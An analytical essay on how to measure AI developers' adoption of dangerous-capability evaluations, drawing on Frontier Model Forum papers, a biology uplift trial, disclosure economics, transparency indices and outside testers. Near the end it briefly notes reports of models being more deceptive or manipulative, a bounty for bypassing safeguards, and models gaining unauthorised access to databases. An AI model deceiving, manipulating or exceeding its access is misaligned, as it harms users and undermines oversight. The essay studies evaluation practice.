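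The FMF's "Cited By" list adds Amazon to the earlier count of Cybench users, which had Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The total becomes four of eleven firms (36%) if Amazon and Microsoft are added to the nine in the index, although the list and the earlier count cover different periods. The list does not independently confirm that count, because the FMF compiled it from members' own model cards, system cards and technical reports. The FMF calls the list non-comprehensive, so a firm's absence is weak evidence that it did not use Cybench. A listed firm may also have cited the benchmark without running it.

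Adoption counts depend on how benchmarks are categorized. The FMF's 2025 report gives SWE-bench as an example of a test of autonomous ability, while the 2026 report lists SWE-bench Verified among "offensive cyber benchmarks". A researcher who accepted the second label would count Google DeepMind and OpenAI as using a named hacking benchmark because they tested whether their models can repair code.

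The FMF describes several general evaluation methods: capture-the-flag exercises, simulated networks, benchmarks, expert red-teaming and controlled trials. It says that developers "often" run hacking evaluations at three stages: before they add safeguards, after they add them, and close to release. This is a claim about what firms do, and it covers timing that many system cards leave vague. The FMF also acknowledges that developers don't standardise the tools and prompts they give a model in capture-the-flag exercises, which makes results hard to compare between firms.

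*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2026, mostly gives advice, despite the word "practices" in its title. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The FMF advises, for example, that "adversarial elicitation should be conducted by native speakers in target languages", but names no developer that does this. It also reports that tests for these risks are currently mostly in English. The paper therefore provides little evidence that developers have adopted multilingual testing.

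The brief's one plain claim about current practice is that keeping hacking and CBRN tests private is "increasingly standard". If so, counts of named public benchmarks will miss a growing share of the testing.

### One uplift trial and six members

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) almost certainly reports the Panoplia Laboratories trial that the FMF co-funded and that Google cited for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, formerly Panoplia, and the trial's registration files are still on Panoplia's website.

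The funding and design also match. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that it and the non-profit Sentinel Bio were funding a study comparing novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues began their trial 13 days later and list both organisations among their funders, along with the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. However, the announcement refers to a single leading AI model, while the trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

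The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which reagents to use. To complete the core sequence, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI access did all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

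The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect on the full sequence. Pooling the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

This trial could add six adopters to a table, because all six members helped pay for it through the FMF and the researchers thank staff from each of them for help with design and operations. It could also add three, the number of members whose models were included. A stricter count would include only Google, which reported the trial, or no company at all, because an outside group ran it.

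Counting all six firms that funded the trial as adopters would overstate adoption. Sharing the cost through an industry body shows that a firm thought the question worth studying, but not that it assesses its own models this way. Counting only the three companies whose models were used is also flawed, though less obviously. Participants in the AI group could switch freely between the companies' models and use several at once, so the trial measured the effect of having access to all of them and produced no separate result for Gemini, Claude or GPT. It also came too late to inform the release of these models, since each was either already on the market when the trial began or added to the trial on release.

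It is therefore best to record the trial as one joint study with no individual adopters, and to note that Google reported it. If Anthropic and OpenAI cited the trial in later system cards, the note would list all three companies, but the entry would still count as one study. The study is also excellent evidence that an outside group can run such a trial with more than 150 people, at least when several funders share the cost.

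The trial also shows that the table does not match the industry's stated preference. In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that uplift studies "may be best used to assess ecosystem risk periodically" instead of for each release. Even if every member followed that advice, a count of trials on flagship models would be close to zero, as it is in the Future of Life Institute's index. A row for joint studies would show a regulator what the members had done together, and the regulator could then decide whether an occasional shared trial is enough.

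Shared funding also affects the count of VCT users. SecureBio developed the virology test with money from the AI Safety Fund, which the FMF's four founding members and several philanthropists set up. Two of the three developers recorded as using the VCT by name, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are among those founders. Their use of a test they helped fund suggests that they take it seriously, but they didn't choose it independently of each other.

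### The FMF as a witness

The FMF calls itself "the only industry-supported body dedicated to advancing the safety of frontier AI models". Its annual report describes identifying best practices and supporting standards development as one of its core tasks. The case for believing it is that it has access to information outside researchers do not see. Staff of competing firms discuss their testing in its working groups, and since March 2025 its members have had an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. When the FMF writes that most developers separate their testing teams from their development teams, it is probably in a better position to know than anyone who has read only the system cards.

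Schmitz's warning about the interests of industry associations applies here. The members write the descriptions of good testing and may later have to meet a standard based on them. Cautious lawyers would prefer "may" to "do", which would make the papers understate what firms actually do. But a firm that already runs a test might want the FMF to call it common, which could make the papers overstate its use. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which incentive had more effect. Eder and colleagues' proposal to give outsiders a say partly addresses this problem. The FMF's biology meetings include outside experts, but that only partly fulfills the proposal because the FMF decides what to publish.

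The wet-lab trial involved a similar tension, because its funders were represented on the board that reviewed it. The FMF announced that an "independent advisory board" would review the results before publication, and Hong and colleagues report that the board authorised publication. The FMF and Sentinel Bio each had a representative among the board's ten members, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists Chris Meserole, the FMF's director, as a member. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, and two seats did not give them control of the board. But the main result was fairly reassuring for AI developers, so its publication doesn't show whether the board would have authorised publication of an alarming one.

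Some of the FMF's statements deserve more trust because they don't flatter its members. It writes that developers often do too little to check whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, that firms score the same benchmark inconsistently, and that dashboards are not established practice. By contrast, its statement that any method which rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions "may be equally valid" suits every member, whichever method they use, so it is weak evidence of what the field accepts.

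The FMF could make its papers far more useful by publishing how many of its members used each method in the past year, without naming them. Members could report this to the FMF under agreed definitions. A statement such as "Four of six members ran an uplift trial on at least one model" would reveal no firm's secrets and would be better evidence of adoption than any statement about what developers commonly do.

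## What can be inferred when a developer reports nothing

Until the FMF publishes such figures, anyone counting adoption has to decide what a blank cell in a table of reported use means. It can mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran the test and didn't say so. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its index that "poor transparency" is hard to tell from "poor strategy and implementation" because companies control what they disclose. It left out some practices for this reason, such as security spending to prevent model theft, which companies rarely disclose.

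Its panel of experts had to grade companies even when they disclosed little. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral published no detailed tests of dangerous capabilities, and all four got an F for risk assessment. Whether that is fair depends on why a company doesn't disclose, which economists have studied since about 1980.

### Why silence can be bad news

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can report a fact, conceal it or be vague about it, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom shows that a buyer who understands the salesman's motives will assume that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. Sanford Grossman had reached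 the same conclusion by essentially the same argument.

In a hypothetical example, five developers have all run the same safety test, and readers know that they have. The results range from 1 (alarming) to 5 (reassuring), with one developer at each level.

1. If all five stay silent, readers assume the average, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 look better by publishing, so they publish.
2. Readers now know that the silent developers have results of 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2. The developer with 3 publishes.
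3. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 1 is left, and readers can work out its result anyway.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI developers, a blank cell would be a confession.

The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Milgrom notes that if a salesman claims his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. If a developer says its model is below a danger threshold without giving a score, a reader who reasons this way would infer that the model is only just below it.

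Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports his best ones, and the buyer assumes each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. A system card has a similar limit, since a developer that ran twenty tests may describe only eight. If readers know about all twenty, they should assume the other twelve had unimpressive results, but shouldn't conclude that the developer never ran them.

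### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling depends on disclosure being free and truthful, and on readers being able to tell when a company is withholding something. Milgrom admits that his model takes the last condition to an extreme, because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

In a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, disclosure has a cost, so a manager discloses only news above some threshold. As *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises the result, a higher fixed cost means a higher threshold. Suppose publishing costs each developer in the example the equivalent of 0.75 points. The developer with a result of 2 would gain only 0.5 points by publishing, because readers' estimate of its result would rise from 1.5 to 2. It therefore stays silent, as does the developer with 1. If the cost rises to 1.25 points,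 the developer with 3 also stays silent, so a silent developer may have an average result.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's earnings. One of his explanations is that outsiders don't know whether a manager has any information to release.

The effect is visible if the example also includes five developers that never ran the test, and disclosure is free again. Readers can't tell which silent developers ran it, and they treat an untested model as average, with a value of 3. The developers with results of 3, 4 and 5 publish. The other seven stay silent: five with no result and two with results of 1 and 2. Their average value is about 2.6, so the developer with a result of 2 would look worse if it published. Three of the five developers that ran the test report it, and the two that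 don't have the worst results.

Developers that did not run the test also benefit from the confusion. Readers give them 2.6, but would give 1 to a developer that published an alarming result. A developer that expects a bad result therefore has some reason not to test.

A later paper, Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, suggests a partial remedy. It finds that firms disclose more when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. By the same logic, a public list of the tests each developer ran, even without scores, would pressure developers to publish the scores.

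In a newer model, from *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), the manager still discloses only sufficiently favourable news, even with both disclosure costs and uncertainty about what the manager knows. But these are models of share prices and sales, and Verrecchia (2001) warns in *Essays on Disclosure* that the field has no unifying theory. The models are much more useful for working out which conditions matter than for predicting what a developer such as xAI will put in its next system card.

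### Whether the conditions hold for AI developers

Truthfulness is probably the condition AI developers come closest to meeting, since false claims in a system card are risky. But they could leave a test out for several reasons.

**Hazardous detail.** Publishing some details of a biological test could help an attacker, and may draw attention to a method of attack that few people had considered. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body. The risk is a good reason to withhold sample questions, but not to hide that a test took place. Counting adoption requires little more than the name of the test and confirmation that the developer ran it, and five of the nine developers already publish that much about at least one chemical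 or biological test.

**Trade secrets.** Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. Tests of AI research ability are a likely example, because developers often build them from their own work. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on changes to a large internal code repository, on 41 real bugs from its research experiments, and on 20 problems that had each held up senior staff for at least a day. OpenAI could describe these tests without releasing the tasks. The scores may be more sensitive, since a rival could use them to judge how close the company is to automating its own research.

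Zhu, in lecture slides on Verrecchia's 1983 model, suggests that the costs of disclosure could fall over time and that the threshold for disclosure would fall with them. A developer might then publish a result once its AI model is out of date, and a count made when the AI model was released would miss it.

Writing up a test also takes staff time, and McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually produce their reports on tight commercial schedules. A developer may leave out a minor test with an unremarkable result to meet a launch date, without intending to hide anything.

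**Liability.** A company's lawyers may worry that a published result would later help prove that the company knew about a danger. The Future of Life Institute reports that lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots have multiplied, which makes the worry reasonable. But those suits concern self-harm rather than weapons or hacking, and they don't show that any developer left out a test for this reason. Liability can also be a reason to publish, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, and a hidden result may look worse than a published one. Liability is therefore a possible motive for not reporting, but its strength is unknown.

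The simplest explanation for a blank is that the developer never ran the tests. This is surely correct for some blanks, but outsiders usually can't tell which. The institute records that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but that Z.ai gives no details of any evaluation. Z.ai therefore appears to have tested for something, which may have been biological risks or only offensive language.

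A missing result is stronger evidence that a test wasn't run when the developer otherwise reports thoroughly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has many pages on biology, hacking, AI research and deception, but the institute found nothing in it on whether the model could manipulate people. This omission is decent evidence that OpenAI didn't formally test the model for manipulation. The same omission by Mistral would be almost no evidence, because Mistral published no dangerous capability tests.

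**Results that look bad.** AI developers do publish some unflattering results, although in the theory those that test and stay silent are the ones with the worst results. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and more manipulative than its predecessor. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, though it found no evidence of severe problems. These examples are some evidence against developers hiding everything unfavourable, but they are fairly mild and can't show whether a developer would publish a result that might delay a release.

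It is also unclear which results look bad. In Milgrom's model, every fact concerns the quality of the product, and everyone agrees which facts are favourable. With AI evaluations, however, a high score on a hacking test may impress a customer who wants a capable coding assistant and alarm a regulator. A company some way behind the frontier might therefore leave out a dangerous capability test because its low score would reassure regulators and put off customers. This is speculation about motives, but it means that a silent developer is not necessarily hiding a dangerous model.

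Unravelling also depends on readers thinking worse of a company that stays silent. Milgrom's model has another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. He sets it aside because a sensible buyer wouldn't ignore precise and relevant information, but it may be close to what happens with system cards. A business choosing a model on price and speed may never open the card, and developers told Reuel and colleagues that disclosures about social impact tend to get low priority. The institute's expert panel does mark companies down for silence, but four companies have evidently decided that an F is acceptable.

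If a developer doesn't report using a method, that is evidence that it doesn't use the method, but not proof, because the conditions for unravelling are poorly met. The evidence is stronger when developers that use the method usually report it.

### The chance that a silent developer uses the method

In the example with ten developers, half ran the test and 60% of those reported it. Of the seven silent developers, two had run it, or 29%. The same calculation works for any starting figures. Let *p* be the chance that a developer uses the method, as judged before looking at its documents, and let *r* be the reporting rate, the share of users that say so in public. If developers that don't use the method never claim to, then:

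chance that a silent developer uses the method = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

If *p* is 50% and the reporting rate *r* is 60%, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the denominator is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the probability that a developer who reported nothing used the method is about 29%. If *r* is 90%, the numerator is 0.05 and the denominator is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so the probability falls to about 9%.

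The table gives the result for other starting figures. All of them are illustrative, because both inputs are assumptions.

| Chance of use before reading the documents | Reporting rate 30% | Reporting rate 60% | Reporting rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% |

The prior likelihood that a developer runs a test matters about as much as the reporting rate. If a test is so cheap and familiar that 80% of developers probably run it, and 60% of those report it, a developer that reports nothing is still more likely than not to run it. Cheap tests are also easy to leave out of a system card. By contrast, few developers run human uplift trials, and a company that has paid for weeks of laboratory work will probably want to mention it, unless the result is too sensitive. A missing uplift trial is therefore likely to be stronger evidence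 that the developer didn't run one than a missing multiple-choice benchmark.

Reporting rates also differ between developers. For a developer that publishes almost nothing, the rate might be 5%, and its silence would lower a starting judgement of 50% only to 49%. DeepSeek's row is blank for every method, but a single decision to publish no safety tests would explain all the blanks, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence.

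The formula leaves out the link between a developer's results and whether it reports them. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers use a test, and that 25 of them get reassuring results and 25 get alarming ones. If 22 of those with reassuring results report them but only 8 of those with alarming results do, the overall reporting rate is still 60% and a silent developer still has a 29% chance of being a user. The count of adopters is therefore no less accurate than before. But 17 of the 20 silent users have alarming results, so the published results are far too favorable, with 73% reassuring compared with 50% of all results.

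### Bounds on true adoption

A reader who doesn't want to guess a reporting rate can calculate a range instead. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for data with missing answers. The reader first finds the range that the data allow without any assumption about the missing answers, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows it. Stronger assumptions can narrow the range further but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

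Four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index report tests of AI research ability. The documents alone are consistent with adoption anywhere from 44%, if none of the other five runs such tests, to 100%, if all five do.

One of the five, xAI, publishes detailed results in other areas. If its silence means that it doesn't test AI research ability, at most eight of the nine developers do, and the top of the range falls to 89%.

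The other four developers publish little or nothing. Suppose that they are no more likely to run these tests than the five detailed publishers, of which four do. At most 80% of the four would then use them, or 3.2 developers on average. Adding the four known users gives 7.2 out of nine, which is 80%. (Counting only whole developers, the maximum is seven, or 78%.)

The next table applies the same assumptions to other methods, using the totals from the count of system cards.

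| Method | No assumption about silence | Silent detailed publishers don't use it | Also, the other four use it at no more than the detailed publishers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hacking exercise | 56–100% | 56–100% | 56–100% |
| Any test of AI research ability | 44–100% | 44–89% | 44–80% |
| VCT, by name | 33–100% | 33–78% | 33–60% |
| New human uplift trial on the flagship model | 0–100% | 0–44% | 0% |

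The assumption about xAI is open to doubt. The institute drew its entries on xAI's tests from three pages of the Grok 4.1 card, and a company that writes so little could easily leave out a whole area. The institute's criticism that xAI has "no AI R&D data" is fair of what xAI published, but it doesn't show that the company has no such data.

The assumption about the other four is harder to check. It seems plausible that companies that say little about safety also test less. But the assumption would be wrong if Chinese developers gave their results to regulators instead of the public, or if Mistral shared its tests only with the AI Office. It also depends on the assumption about xAI. If xAI does run AI research tests without reporting them, then all five detailed publishers run them, so their rate becomes 100% and the top of the range goes back to 100%.

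In the bottom row, the range for uplift trials narrows from every possible value to exactly zero solely because the assumptions change, since every column uses the same documents. Anyone who quotes the zero should also state the assumptions behind it.

Even under the widest range, a majority of these nine developers run some kind of hacking exercise, because the minimum is 56% if none of the silent ones do. For AI research tests, the range includes both a majority and a minority under every set of assumptions, but evidence of one more user would establish a majority. The ranges also set a minimum for the reporting rate. Four developers report AI research tests and at most nine run them, so at least 44% of those that run them report doing so.

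### When a reported test counts for too much

The lower ends of these ranges are correct only if every reported test should be counted. If a stricter coding rule excluded one of the four AI research entries, the lower end for that category would drop from 44% to 33%.

An entry can fail because the developer tested a different version of the model. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests, as described earlier. Outside testers often see only an early version. The Future of Life Institute reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, limited its conclusion on GPT-5.5 to the version it had evaluated.

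A developer may also run only part of a test. Google DeepMind left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks because they need internet access. OpenAI used 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of whether a model can exploit known types of flaw in web software. Both companies disclosed what they left out, and neither omission looks like an attempt to mislead. But a table that records only "yes" for RE-Bench doesn't show that Google DeepMind skipped two tasks.

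Poor testing is harder to spot. A low score may come from weak elicitation or active safeguards instead of a lack of ability, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers often can't tell which, so a careless developer gets the same tick for testing as a careful one.

A developer may also have chosen a test because the result was good. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one version of a test. If the developer tries five independent versions and reports only the most reassuring result, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that the model will look safe in the report, even if everything in the report is true. Staufer and colleagues point out more generally that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if the developer reports it selectively.

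The evidence that AI developers report results selectively comes mostly from ordinary performance benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues cite work showing that companies have tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, and have compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. They treat the same behaviour in safety testing as a future possibility, and there is little evidence beyond this.

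A developer that reports only its good results still ran those tests, so it is correct to count it as using them. But selective reporting makes the count weaker evidence of best practice, because a developer that would have left a test out of its report after a bad result hasn't really accepted that test as a way to judge its models.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) measured the problem directly in medicine by comparing 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what later appeared in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as negative. A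 doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA had judged 51% positive.

The reporting rate was 97% for favourable results and 39% for negative or questionable ones, even counting trials that were published with a positive spin. Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had negative or questionable results, much as Dye's explanation would predict. AI developers may report more or less selectively than drug companies did. They publish their own system cards, so journals' rejection of dull results can't explain what they omit, and a high score on a dangerous capability test can help sales.

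Turner and colleagues could make the comparison only because drug companies had to register these trials with the FDA before anyone knew the results. System cards don't list every test a developer began, so readers can't work out from the cards alone how many went unreported.

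## Questionnaires, outside evaluators and reports required by law

Turner and colleagues could identify unpublished drug trials because a regulator held a list of the trials companies had registered. Researchers who count AI evaluation methods have no equivalent list, but they can check system cards against three other sources: developers' answers to questionnaires, outside testers' findings, and reports required by law.

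Developers have the most control over questionnaires, because they decide whether to answer and outsiders can rarely check their answers. Outside evaluators form their own view of a model, but the developer usually decides how much access they get before release and often what they may publish. Developers cannot choose whether to file a report required by law, but they normally write it themselves, and researchers may have no right to read it.

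### What developers disclose when someone asks

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough measure of how much a questionnaire adds to public documents. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score AI developers on 100 indicators of openness, covering how they build their models, what they say about the models' abilities and risks, and how people use them. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers scored ten developers from public documents, and the average was 37. About six months later they kept the same indicators but asked developers to submit reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58.

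Much of that rise came from asking developers for information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers each disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If all of those indicators earned a point, about 41 of the 58 points, or 71%, came from information that was already public.

That 71% is a rough reporting rate for everything in the index, and the rate for dangerous capability tests could be very different. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new information in 2024 was concentrated in three areas: human labour in creating training data, the computing power used for training, and the policies that govern users. None of these is a type of safety test. Developers could also leave a sensitive fact out of their submission, as they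 had left it off their websites.

Several companies clarified in their answers that they did not use human labour to create training data. A system card seldom lists what a developer didn't do, so a questionnaire is one of the few ways to get a definite "no" about a practice the card doesn't mention.

### Why the 2025 score fell

The index's average fell from 58 to 40.69 in 2025. Most of the comparison with the earlier average is invalid, so the drop is not good evidence that developers became much more careless in a year.

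According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and it also set stricter requirements for several that it kept. A developer that published the same information in both years could therefore have earned a point for it only in 2024.

The group of companies had also changed. Four of the 13 were new: DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall. The rest of the fall is also hard to interpret, because five of the 14 developers in the 2024 edition were no longer in the index.

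The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers compiled the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had submitted reports the year before. Asking companies for information had added details on 16.6 indicators per developer in 2024, so a company that stops answering will probably lose points even if nothing else about it changes. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by 5.

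Part of the decline is real. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, although both still submitted reports. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing certain facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The company became less transparent, but it presumably still measures its computing power, so the omission doesn't show whether its practice changed.

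The 2025 edition does support one finding from the close comparison of model reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose that they have evaluated a model's abilities and risks, but often say little about their methods or give too little detail for anyone to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the ability being tested.

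The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, these companies will tend to report only the tests their peers report, which would make their testing look more uniform than it is.

### The AI Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute sends the companies in its index a questionnaire with questions closer to safety testing. The 2026 version had 35 questions and went out on 20 April. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time xAI had not responded since the index began.

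Five companies answered the survey, and four of them already published detailed results. The fifth, Z.ai, was the only respondent among the four companies whose rows are nearly empty. It said it had not commissioned any outside testing of GLM-5 before release, which readers could not have learned from public documents.

The winter 2025 survey shows more clearly how much a count from public documents can miss. The Future of Life Institute recorded outside testing before release for five of eight developers (63%). Its evidence for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included public documents, but it cited only the survey for xAI and Z.ai. A count from public documents alone would therefore have found three of eight (38%).

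At most 60% of the developers that used outside testers had said so publicly. The true share could be lower, because Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud may have used outside testers without telling the public or the institute. The numbers are very small and cover only one practice, but they come from real answers rather than an assumed rate.

The companies' answers may not be reliable. xAI said that it had given outside testers more than five weeks of access to a version of Grok 4 without safety training, but it didn't name them, so nobody could ask them to confirm it. Z.ai named a partner, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to China's industry ministry. Z.ai said the work covered "general safety issues", although the same entry refers to outside evaluations of scheming and offensive hacking. Companies also have a reason to describe their practices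 favorably, because they know a panel will use their answers to grade them.

A survey can also create false trends when a company stops answering it. In summer 2026 the institute's entry for xAI's outside testing was "not specified in the system card". xAI may have stopped using outside testers, or it may only have stopped answering the questionnaire. A researcher comparing the two editions should record the missing response as a change in the evidence.

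The survey provides much less information about tests that developers run themselves. Its only section on testing has six questions about outside testers, compared with 16 questions on whistleblowing. The institute's sheet on human uplift trials cites system cards but no survey answers. A future edition of the survey could ask each company whether it had run such a trial in the past year, on which model and with how many participants. The answers would resolve more than another close reading of the cards.

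### What interviews add

Interviews can show why a developer left something out. Reuel and colleagues held semi-structured interviews with commercial and non-profit developers, covering set topics but letting the conversation develop. They found that developers gave disclosures about social impact low priority unless there was a commercial or legal reason to make them.

These interviews weaken the inference that a company that reports nothing must have had bad results. In the economic models, a firm stays silent because of what it knows, but the companies in these interviews did so more because nobody inside had a strong enough reason to write the material up. The study covered subjects such as bias and energy use rather than weapons or hacking, so developers may treat dangerous capability tests differently. Still, the interviews suggest that a legal duty to report could sharply increase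 reporting without any change in testing.

### Outside evaluators

Several developers let outside organisations test a model before release. Some testers are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. Others are non-profits or companies, such as Apollo Research and Irregular, a firm that tests models for hacking ability. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute recorded in summer 2026 from company documents and survey answers.

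| Developer and model | Outside testers | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and individual red-teamers | Pre-release findings need OpenAI's approval; testers may publish freely on the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Google writes its own summary and has the final say |
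| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Not specified |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not specified | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to its survey answer | – |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | No public mention | – |

Four of the nine developers (44%) had outside testing on these models. All four also reported their own dangerous capability tests, so the outside testing mostly confirms entries that were already filled in. Because the sheet lists outside cyber tests for all four, the count of hacking exercises no longer depends only on those developers' accounts of their own work.

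Outside reports can also show how a test worked. UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a person more than ten hours. It measured the model's progress by the time a human would have needed to get as far, which it estimated at about five hours. For GPT-5.5, it set limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on simulated networks. Researchers need such details on scoring and elicitation to decide whether two tests count as one method.

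#### Who decides what the public sees

OpenAI gave the fullest account of its publication rules. Once a model is on the market, anyone OpenAI has worked with can test the public version and publish without permission. Findings from before release are covered by a confidentiality agreement and need OpenAI's approval to be published. OpenAI has the final say on what appears in its system card, though it shows testers its summaries so they can correct factual errors. Some testers, including the two government institutes in certain cases, prefer not to publish their full findings.

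METR's report on GPT-5 shows that a tester can publish a complete account under such rules. But when a tester publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether it did no work, chose to keep the results private or failed to get approval to publish them. Reports of outside testing are better evidence that a test took place than of how the model performed, because the developer can name the tester but withhold an unfavorable result.

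Google also controls the wording in its own documents, and it used to reveal even less. In the winter sheet, the institute noted that the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro were civil society and commercial organisations that Google did not name. The summer sheet listed three names. A count of developers that use outside testers would show no change for Google, but a count of its named testers would rise from zero to three.

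Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws, are also public tests with private results. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five of OpenAI's biology questions. It advertised the programme, but participants had to keep their prompts and findings confidential. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say little more than that it exists and that they took part.

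#### How independent the testers are

Developers commonly pay outside testers. OpenAI offers payment to all of its outside testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. It lists no financial ties with UK AISI, CAISI or METR, but it gives free model access to testers who need it. Google also pays its testers, on similar terms. Anthropic and Meta gave no details about payment. Paid testers can do honest work, but those hoping for a contract on the next model have some reason to avoid a public disagreement with the developer about the current one.

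Time may be a tighter limit on outside testing. No outside tester had continuous access to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for more than three weeks before release. OpenAI's outside testers finished after the company's staff were already using the model widely, while Meta's finished before broad internal use. The institute's summary describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, which is inconsistent with its entry for Meta.

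Developers also share outside evaluators. Apollo Research tested models for three of the four developers, and UK AISI, Irregular and SecureBio each tested for two. If Apollo used the same deception test for all three of its clients, a table could show three adopters of a method that one organisation had chosen. The clients' decisions to hire Apollo would still be some evidence of a shared professional view, because they could have hired another evaluator, but it would be weaker evidence than three developers choosing the same test independently.

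Searching for evaluators' names can also produce false matches. The institute lists METR among OpenAI's testers but adds that METR's work was not directly on GPT-5.5, so anyone who relied on a search for "METR" would wrongly count it as a tester of that model.

None of this outside work included checking the developer's own tests. The institute looked for independent experts who had verified that a company ran its internal evaluations as described and interpreted them fairly, but found none for any of the nine companies.

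### When an accident reveals a test

A test that goes wrong can become public even if the developer never mentions it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that AI models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. If a similar incident happens during an evaluation, an account of it may reveal who was testing which model, and a researcher can compare that account with the public record.

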